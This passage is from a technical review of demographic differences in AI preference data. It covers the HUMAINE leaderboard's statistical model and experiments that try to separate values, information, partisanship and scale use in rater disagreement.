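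The shifts for ethnicity and politics give a rough idea of how large a shift noise could cause, since those groups were also small. The age shift is about twice as large, so noise probably doesn't explain all of it. But weaker shrinkage on the age axis also leaves more noise in the estimates, so the true contrast may be smaller.

The difference between the politics and ethnicity shifts is too small to interpret. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), the announcement of the first release, covered 27 models and 21,352 comparisons and reported moderate disagreement between ethnic groups and low disagreement between political ones. The 2026 results, which added one model and about 2,600 comparisons, showed a slightly larger shift for politics than for ethnicity. Age groups differed most in both releases. The 2025 announcement also reported that group differences were not large enough to fundamentally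 alter the top rankings, a more cautious reading than the 2026 paper's warning about models that fail to generalize across ages.

### Ties by age and by question

On the overall question, ties rose from 9.7% among the youngest participants to 12.5% among the oldest. On task performance they rose from 32% to 39%, while on communication style they stayed between 17% and 20% in every age band. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell models apart by how useful they are. Older participants may instead have been more willing to admit that they saw no difference, or they may have chosen topics on which the models performed alike. The statistical model has one tie parameter per question for all ages, so it cannot represent any of these explanations directly.

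The differences between questions are much larger. Only 10% of answers about the overall winner were ties, compared with 65% for trust, ethics and safety. That leaves about 21,600 decisive answers for the overall ranking and about 8,400 for the safety ranking. For two evenly matched models, these tie rates correspond to ν of about 0.2 and 3.7. With the higher value, A's baseline advantage of 0.2 would produce 21% wins for A, 14% for B and 65% ties.

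A tie on safety doesn't show that two models are equally safe. Most participants asked for information on subjects such as health, sports and cooking, and many conversations may never have tested either model's ethics. The form had no "not applicable" option, so participants with nothing to judge would probably have chosen a tie.

### Additive axes

The model adds the three adjustments, so it has no intersectional effects of the kind that Homan and colleagues estimated in DICES. If being over 55 lowers Magistral's skill by 0.2, it does so by the same amount for Democrats and Republicans. Partial pooling only changes the size of the adjustments already in the model, so it cannot make the age gap differ by party, although Petrova and colleagues write that it absorbs some of the interactions.

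Petrova and colleagues tested the assumption on tie rates. For each pair of demographic axes, they predicted every combination's tie rate from its two groups' averages and measured how far the actual rate differed from the prediction. These differences, which reflect interactions between the axes, accounted for 7% to 41% of the variance between combinations in the United States and 29% to 50% in the United Kingdom. They take the larger figures as evidence that some traits combine in complex ways.

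The percentages don't support that conclusion, because chance alone can produce larger ones. In a table of three age bands by four ethnic groups, random differences would put an average of 6/11 of the variance, or 55%, in the interaction. The corresponding averages for the other tables are between 50% and 63%, and each of the six observed percentages is below its table's average. The largest American deviation was 2.0 percentage points, but the smallest American cell has 170 answers, so a tie rate of 10% there would have a standard error of 2.3 points. The largest British deviation was 8.5 points, but some British cells are tiny. The cell for Black supporters of Reform UK has 26 observations, which gives a standard error of about 6 points.

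More importantly, tie rates don't show which model people prefer. If young Democrats favored Magistral and young Republicans favored Gemini, both groups could still choose ties 10% of the time, and the test would find no difference between them. The additive assumption remains untested for preferences. Petrova and colleagues left out three-way interactions because the typical combination of age, ethnicity and politics has only 105 observations. They consider two-way terms feasible and suggest them for future work.

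### Topics and returning participants

Participants chose their own topics, so topic may be confounded with demographic group, as in PRISM. For example, a model that is especially good at health questions will rank higher in a group that asks more of them. The published equations have no term for topic. Prolific could add one, because GPT-4.1 has already classified the conversations by subject. Prolific's 2025 announcement listed the relation between topics and demographics as a next step.

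The equations also have no term for the individual rater. Two people with the same age band, ethnicity and politics get the same η for a pair of models, even if one always likes short replies and the other long ones. If everyone made only one comparison, omitting this term would not make the uncertainty intervals too narrow, because differences in personal taste would be part of the random variation between independent votes.

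People could return, however, once for each group they belonged to and again in later rounds of data collection. The model treats a returning participant's votes as if they came from different people. If each person makes m comparisons and the votes of one person have a correlation of ρ, the true variance of an average is larger than the model assumes by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The published totals include 119,890 answers to five questions, which amount to 23,978 comparisons, or 1.02 per participant. That figure suggests that repeat comparisons by the same person hardly matter, but the number of participants may include some people more than once. In December 2025, *Prolific in 2025* (Sinha, 2025) reported nearly 27,000 evaluators. A later Prolific report, on data through June 2026, counts only 23,707 people but 116,536 classified conversations, or about 2.5 comparisons per person.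 Prolific may have started counting unique people, or it may have dropped some of the early data.

With an average of 2.5 comparisons per participant and an assumed correlation of 0.2 between comparisons by the same participant, the variance would be 1.3 times as large and the intervals 14% wider. Gemini 2.5 Pro's probability of being best would then fall from 95.6% to about 93% if it had only one serious rival. The correlation is probably lower than 0.2, because returning participants received new pairs of models, and a preference for short replies affects a comparison only when the two models' replies differ in length.

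A rater term would matter more for interpreting the skills. With one comparison per person, the data cannot show whether a small average advantage for A reflects a slight preference that almost everyone shares or a split between two groups with opposing preferences. The 95.6% is the probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest average skill, and does not measure how many people like it best.

### The leaderboard since the paper

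The rankings in the paper are out of date. Gemini 3 Pro was leading by December 2025, when Sinha reported that age was still the largest source of disagreement. Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, reported that the leaderboard had 54 models by July 2026, including three from the GPT-5.6 family. Rank shifts on this longer list are not comparable with the earlier ones, since an average shift of 2.8 places among 28 models would correspond proportionally to about 5.4 among 54.

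The method appears to be the same. Prolific's *Leaderboards* page still describes a hierarchical Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, but that description may be old because the page also gives the original count of 27 language models.

According to the report on data through June 2026, demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge, and attempts to predict their preferences get no higher than 66%. Rankings can still differ greatly between groups. If half the population picked A 54.5% of the time and the other half 41.4%, as in the worked comparison, A would win in the first group and lose in the second, but group membership would explain only 1.7% of the variance in whether a person picked A.

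## Whether a group difference reflects values, knowledge or partisanship

Different causes can produce the same group effect. Suppose annotators rate how misleading a news article about a tax cut is on a 7-point scale, and Democrats average 5.0 while Republicans average 4.0. At least four explanations fit this 1.0-point gap.

| Cause | How it could produce the gap | A change that should narrow it |
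|---|---|---|
| Values | Democrats object more to an article that ignores the cut's effect on poor families | None, if the values are stable |
| Information | Democrats have read a report that contradicts the article | Showing both groups the same evidence |
| Partisan motive | Republicans want their party's policy to look good | Hiding the party's name, or rewarding accuracy |
| Scale use | Both groups see the same fault, but Democrats call it a 5 and Republicans a 4 | Illustrating each point on the scale with an example |

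A regression estimates only the sum:

gap = values + information + partisan motive + scale use

The predicted ratings are the same whether values account for the whole 1.0-point gap between the groups or values, information, motive and scale use each account for 0.25. Thousands more ratings would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not show how much each cause contributes. Comparing many articles helps a little, because a difference in scale use should appear on all of them, but the effects of values, information and motive can all change with the topic. A gap that reverses whenever an article favors the other party could reflect partisanship, but it would also appear if each side's news outlets mainly reported the other side's errors.

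Researchers can learn more by changing one possible cause of the gap between groups for a random half of the raters. If the gap is 1.0 points in the control half and 0.6 in the treated half, that cause accounts for 0.4 points. This doesn't hold if the treatment changes several causes at once, and if the treatment is weak, the remaining 0.6 may still include some of the cause's effect. Such experiments also need large samples, because the change in the gap is a difference between two differences. With halves of equal size, its standard error is 1.4 times that of either gap.

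### Changing the party label

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, tested whether a party's name changes how people read its policies. They gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and asked whether each was positive about immigration, negative about it, or neutral or unclear. They randomly attributed each statement to one of four parties or to none. One coder might read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", and another the same sentence beginning "We Greens".

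*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) reanalyzed these data and repeated the experiment with four language models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta. The table shows how far each name shifted the answers, compared with no name, on the latent scale of an ordered logistic model. Positive numbers mean coders judged the statement more favorable to immigration. The standard errors are about 0.2.

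| Party named | Human coders | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +1.06 | +2.19 |
| Social Democrats (center-left) | 0.00 | +1.03 |
| People's Party (center-right) | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Freedom Party (radical right) | −0.80 | −2.77 |

Only the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party had a clear effect on the human coders' answers. The Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" answer by 22 percentage points, and 19 of those points came from statements that would otherwise have been coded as neutral or unclear. This fits Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's conclusion that coders rely on the party's name when a statement is ambiguous. Their abstract states the result for the radical right backwards. The negative coefficient means that coders were more likely to call a statement anti-immigration when it carried the Freedom Party's name.

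Because the wording was identical, the names must have caused these shifts, but that does not make the shifts partisan. Anyone who follows Austrian politics knows that the Greens are friendlier to immigration than the Freedom Party is, so the name is evidence about what a vague sentence means. To detect favoritism, researchers would also need each coder's own party:

rating = statement + party named + coder's party + (party named × coder's party)

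Knowledge that all coders share would appear in the second term. If a party's supporters read its statements differently from everyone else, that favoritism would appear in the last term, but ten coders are far too few to estimate that term.

The language models' results support the explanation based on knowledge. The models have no party they want to win, and Vallejo Vera and Driggers attribute the shifts in the models' judgments to the contexts in which party names appear in the training text. The models may also have learned some partisan habits from that text, but their results suggest that a party name can change judgments substantially without any wish to help one side.

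Vallejo Vera and Driggers also conclude that party names affect the models more than people. In the comparison they use, the Greens' name raised the models' chance of answering "positive" by 46 points, about twice the human figure. This may exaggerate the difference, because logistic coefficients grow as random variation shrinks, and the models mostly repeated their answers from run to run. In an analysis without a term for each statement, the effect on the models was only 14 points. The Social Democrats' name is better evidence, since it had a clear effect on the models and none on people.

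A shift of this kind is an error if the label should record what the sentence states, and a developer can prevent it by hiding the party's name. If the label should record what the party intends, the name is useful information and hiding it would make the labels worse.

### Changing the evidence

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, varied what raters knew. They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk to rate how misleading 368 news articles were, on a scale from 1 to 7, and randomly assigned each worker to one of three conditions:

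- **No research.** Workers opened the article and rated it.
- **Own search.** Workers first searched for evidence and submitted a link to the best they found.
- **Shared links.** Workers first reviewed up to four links from the own-search condition, namely the most popular among liberals, among moderates, among conservatives and overall.

In each condition, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article, for almost 60,000 ratings in all. Raters counted as liberal if they leaned both liberal and Democratic, and as conservative if they leaned both conservative and Republican. Resnick and colleagues averaged each side's ratings of each article, then correlated the two sides' averages across articles. The articles came from two collections. Facebook's algorithms had flagged the first for possible fact-checking, and the second consisted of popular articles from mainstream and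 low-quality sites.

| Articles | No research | Own search | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| First collection, political | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| First collection, other | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Second collection | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

A correlation ignores any constant difference between the groups. If conservatives rated every article exactly one point lower than liberals, the correlation would still be 1. It therefore leaves out most differences in scale use and captures disagreement about which articles are the most misleading.

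Random error also lowers the correlation between liberals and conservatives, but a reduction in error explains little of the improvement. That correlation rose by 0.085, while the ceiling set by random error, which is the correlation expected between two random panels of 18, rose by only 0.02. Judging by how well individual raters agreed, the ceiling was about 0.93 without research, 0.94 with raters' own searches and 0.95 with shared links.

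Self-selection is a more serious concern for the own-search condition. Of the people assigned to it, 28% passed the qualification test, compared with 41% in the control condition, so the workers who remained may have been more conscientious. The shared-links condition had a pass rate of 39%, close to the control's, and the highest agreement between the two sides, so selection probably doesn't explain the main result.

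Both kinds of research supply information, but they may also weaken partisan motives, because someone who has just looked for evidence may feel more obliged to be accurate. The experiment therefore shows that part of the gap was not a fixed difference in values, but it doesn't show how much of that part was due to ignorance.

Reading the same links can also lead people to agree on the same mistakes. Resnick and colleagues had four journalists rate all the articles and tested how well different panels predicted the rating of a journalist who was not on the panel. When lay raters did their own searches, about 15 of them predicted as well as three journalists. When they were given shared links, liberals and conservatives agreed more, but even 54 lay raters did not predict as well as three journalists. As with Community Notes, agreement between opposing sides does not show that their ratings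 are accurate.

Liberals predicted the journalists' ratings better than conservatives did. Without research, about four liberals did as well as one journalist, while 18 conservatives did worse. Resnick and colleagues express the problem as

judgment = truth + group offset + rater noise

and divide the group offset into limited expertise and ideological bias. They say they cannot tell these apart. The liberals may have known more, or the journalists may have shared their leanings. After searching for themselves, about five or six conservatives matched one journalist. This suggests that conservatives had lacked some relevant information, though search engines may also have led them to the sources that journalists trust.

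On political articles, the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' ratings was near 0.8 whether raters searched for evidence separately or were given the same links. If the two groups had disagreed only because they found different evidence, sharing the links should have raised the correlation. The remaining disagreement could come from values, partisan motives or different trust in the linked sources.

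### Changing the incentive

Survey researchers have studied partisan motives with factual questions, which leave less room for values. In 1988, a national survey asked Americans whether unemployment had risen or fallen since 1980. It had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%, but only about 30% of strong Democrats said it had improved, compared with over 80% of strong Republicans. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked whether people believe such answers or give them to make their party look good.

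They ran two nationally representative surveys while George W. Bush was president, with 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each had five questions with known answers, such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt. In 2004, a randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, one group earned $2 per correct answer, and another received no money but read that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important. Time limits made it harder to look up the answers.

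An error is "congenial" if it flatters the respondent's party. For a Republican at the time, that usually meant making the economy look better than it was. The measure of bias is

partisan bias = % congenial errors − % uncongenial errors

so ignorance that leads to errors in both directions equally cancels out.

| Group | Congenial errors | Uncongenial errors | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both surveys, no incentive | 39.6% | 28.1% | 11.5 points |
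| Both surveys, paid | 34.8% | 28.7% | 6.1 points |
| 2008, no incentive | 38.3% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| 2008, paid | 34.1% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |
| 2008, asked to be accurate | 34.9% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |

Payment removed almost half of the bias across both surveys, and in 2008 an appeal that cost nothing worked about as well. These estimates are imprecise. The 5.4-point reduction has a standard error of 2.6, so its 95% interval runs from almost zero to nearly all of the original bias. Prior and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction. In the 2008 survey alone, neither the reduction from payment nor the one from the appeal would be significant in a two-tailed test at the 5% level.

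For a random half of the 2008 respondents, the questions also named President Bush. Naming him appeared to increase the bias and to cut the effect of the incentives by about half, although the second result could easily be chance. Incentives mattered most for people who knew a lot about politics. Without incentives, those people were the most biased, as one would expect if some of them knew the answer but preferred a more flattering one.

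Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, reached a similar conclusion in two experiments that paid participants for correct answers and for "don't know". Small payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and people often recognized that they did not know the answer. Paying for "don't know" matters because people who lack the information may guess in their party's favor. An ordinary survey records such guesses as a partisan difference in beliefs, although they are neither firm beliefs nor deliberate misstatements.

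Paid answers may also be insincere. A Democrat who thinks the official unemployment rate doesn't reflect the real one might still give the official figure because the researchers will pay for it. The gap between the parties' answers would then narrow without their beliefs becoming more alike. The unpaid appeal also worked, which shows that people were not responding only to money. But the objection still stands, because the appeal mentioned government statistics and so hinted at which answers counted as correct. Researchers could check by asking for both the official figure and the respondent's own best estimate. If payment narrowed the gap only for the official figure, people would be reporting what they thought the researchers wanted.

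Payment is harder to apply to most AI labels. No official statistic measures how offensive a joke is, so a developer could pay raters only for agreeing with other raters or with a final verdict, which would reward conformity. The appeal is easier to adapt, because a developer can ask raters to judge a reply by its content, regardless of which party it helps.

### Answers without a stable preference

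All four explanations assume that raters have an opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some do not. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no view on, or form a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind. If members of one group did this more often, their average would shift toward the answers people choose when unsure, and the shift would look like a group effect.

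One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart, and judged that 25 showed no real preference. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. PRISM participants also scored opening replies side by side, and a plain greeting may deserve a lower score next to a better one.

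To compare raters, Ghafouri and colleagues used the PluriHarms harm ratings. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme with at least five ratings:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many of the same rater's scores drawn at random

A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores prompts on the same theme similarly. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how much the scores vary.

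Raters' traits hardly predicted this ratio. In a mixed model with 13 traits of 97 raters, including race, gender, age, education, politics and three psychological factors, no trait was significant at the 5% level. Being female came closest, with a ratio 0.044 higher (standard error 0.024). Differences between raters accounted for only 11% of the remaining variance, compared with 51% for differences between themes. With only 97 raters, however, the test would probably miss a gender gap smaller than about half the standard deviation among raters.

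The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency because prompts on the same theme differ in how harmful they are. The invented scores below are for five prompts, ordered from least to most harmful.

| Rater | Scores | Variance | Ratio, if random sets have a variance of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90, 95, 100, 100, 100 | 20 | 0.01 |
| Lenient | 10, 30, 50, 80, 100 | 1,330 | 0.95 |

Neither rater scores a more harmful prompt below a less harmful one, yet the lenient rater's ratio is close to what random answers would produce. This could explain why raters with high ratios gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take that difference as evidence that unstable judgments tend to be permissive. But if the ratio partly measures leniency, filtering out raters with high ratios would remove a point of view along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave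 open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

Repeating questions is a better test of stability, but it doesn't detect people who consistently interpret a question differently. One group may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Members of each group would repeat their earlier answers, and a model would treat the difference in interpretation as a difference in preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters or checking whether particular questions work differently across groups. If the groups do interpret the word differently, the question needs clearer wording, because subtracting the gap or building a separate model for each group would not make the answers comparable.

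### Strain as a possible cause

Working conditions might also produce group differences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distressing material may change what raters reward. They let the reward in the Bradley-Terry model depend on the rater's state, s:

P(A over B in state s) = σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

A reward model trained on the pooled choices learns the average over all the raters' states. Suppose rested raters choose A 62% of the time and strained raters choose it 27% of the time. If half the choices come from strained raters, A is chosen only about 45% of the time overall, and the reward model will score B higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not correct this. If raters from one country mostly worked longer shifts, the effect of strain could also be mistaken for a national difference in taste.

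This hypothesis is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no results. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and that preference datasets rarely record raters' workloads or what raters saw earlier. Their pilot would examine the outputs of public language models, but many other features of training could also affect those outputs. An annotation company could test the idea more directly by randomly assigning shift lengths and comparing raters' choices on the same pairs.

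### Removing only part of a gap

An experiment can justify removing only the part of a group gap that it changed. If showing both groups the same evidence reduces the gap from 1.0 points to 0.6, subtracting the whole 1.0 would treat the remaining 0.6 as an error too. A developer can instead collect ratings from people who have seen the evidence. The 0.4 is then already gone from the ratings without any statistical correction, and the remaining 0.6 can be studied further.

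The results on factual questions make the strongest case for removing a group difference, because those questions have correct answers and part of the partisan bias seems to disappear when people have a reason to be accurate. The case for keeping a difference is strongest when the question asks for a value judgment and the difference remains after raters see the same evidence, party names are hidden and raters are asked to be accurate. None of these studies applied all three treatments to the same ratings, so the disagreement that remained over political articles is only a possible difference in values. Resnick and colleagues suggest that making group offsets visible may be better than eliminating them when they reflect values or lived experience.
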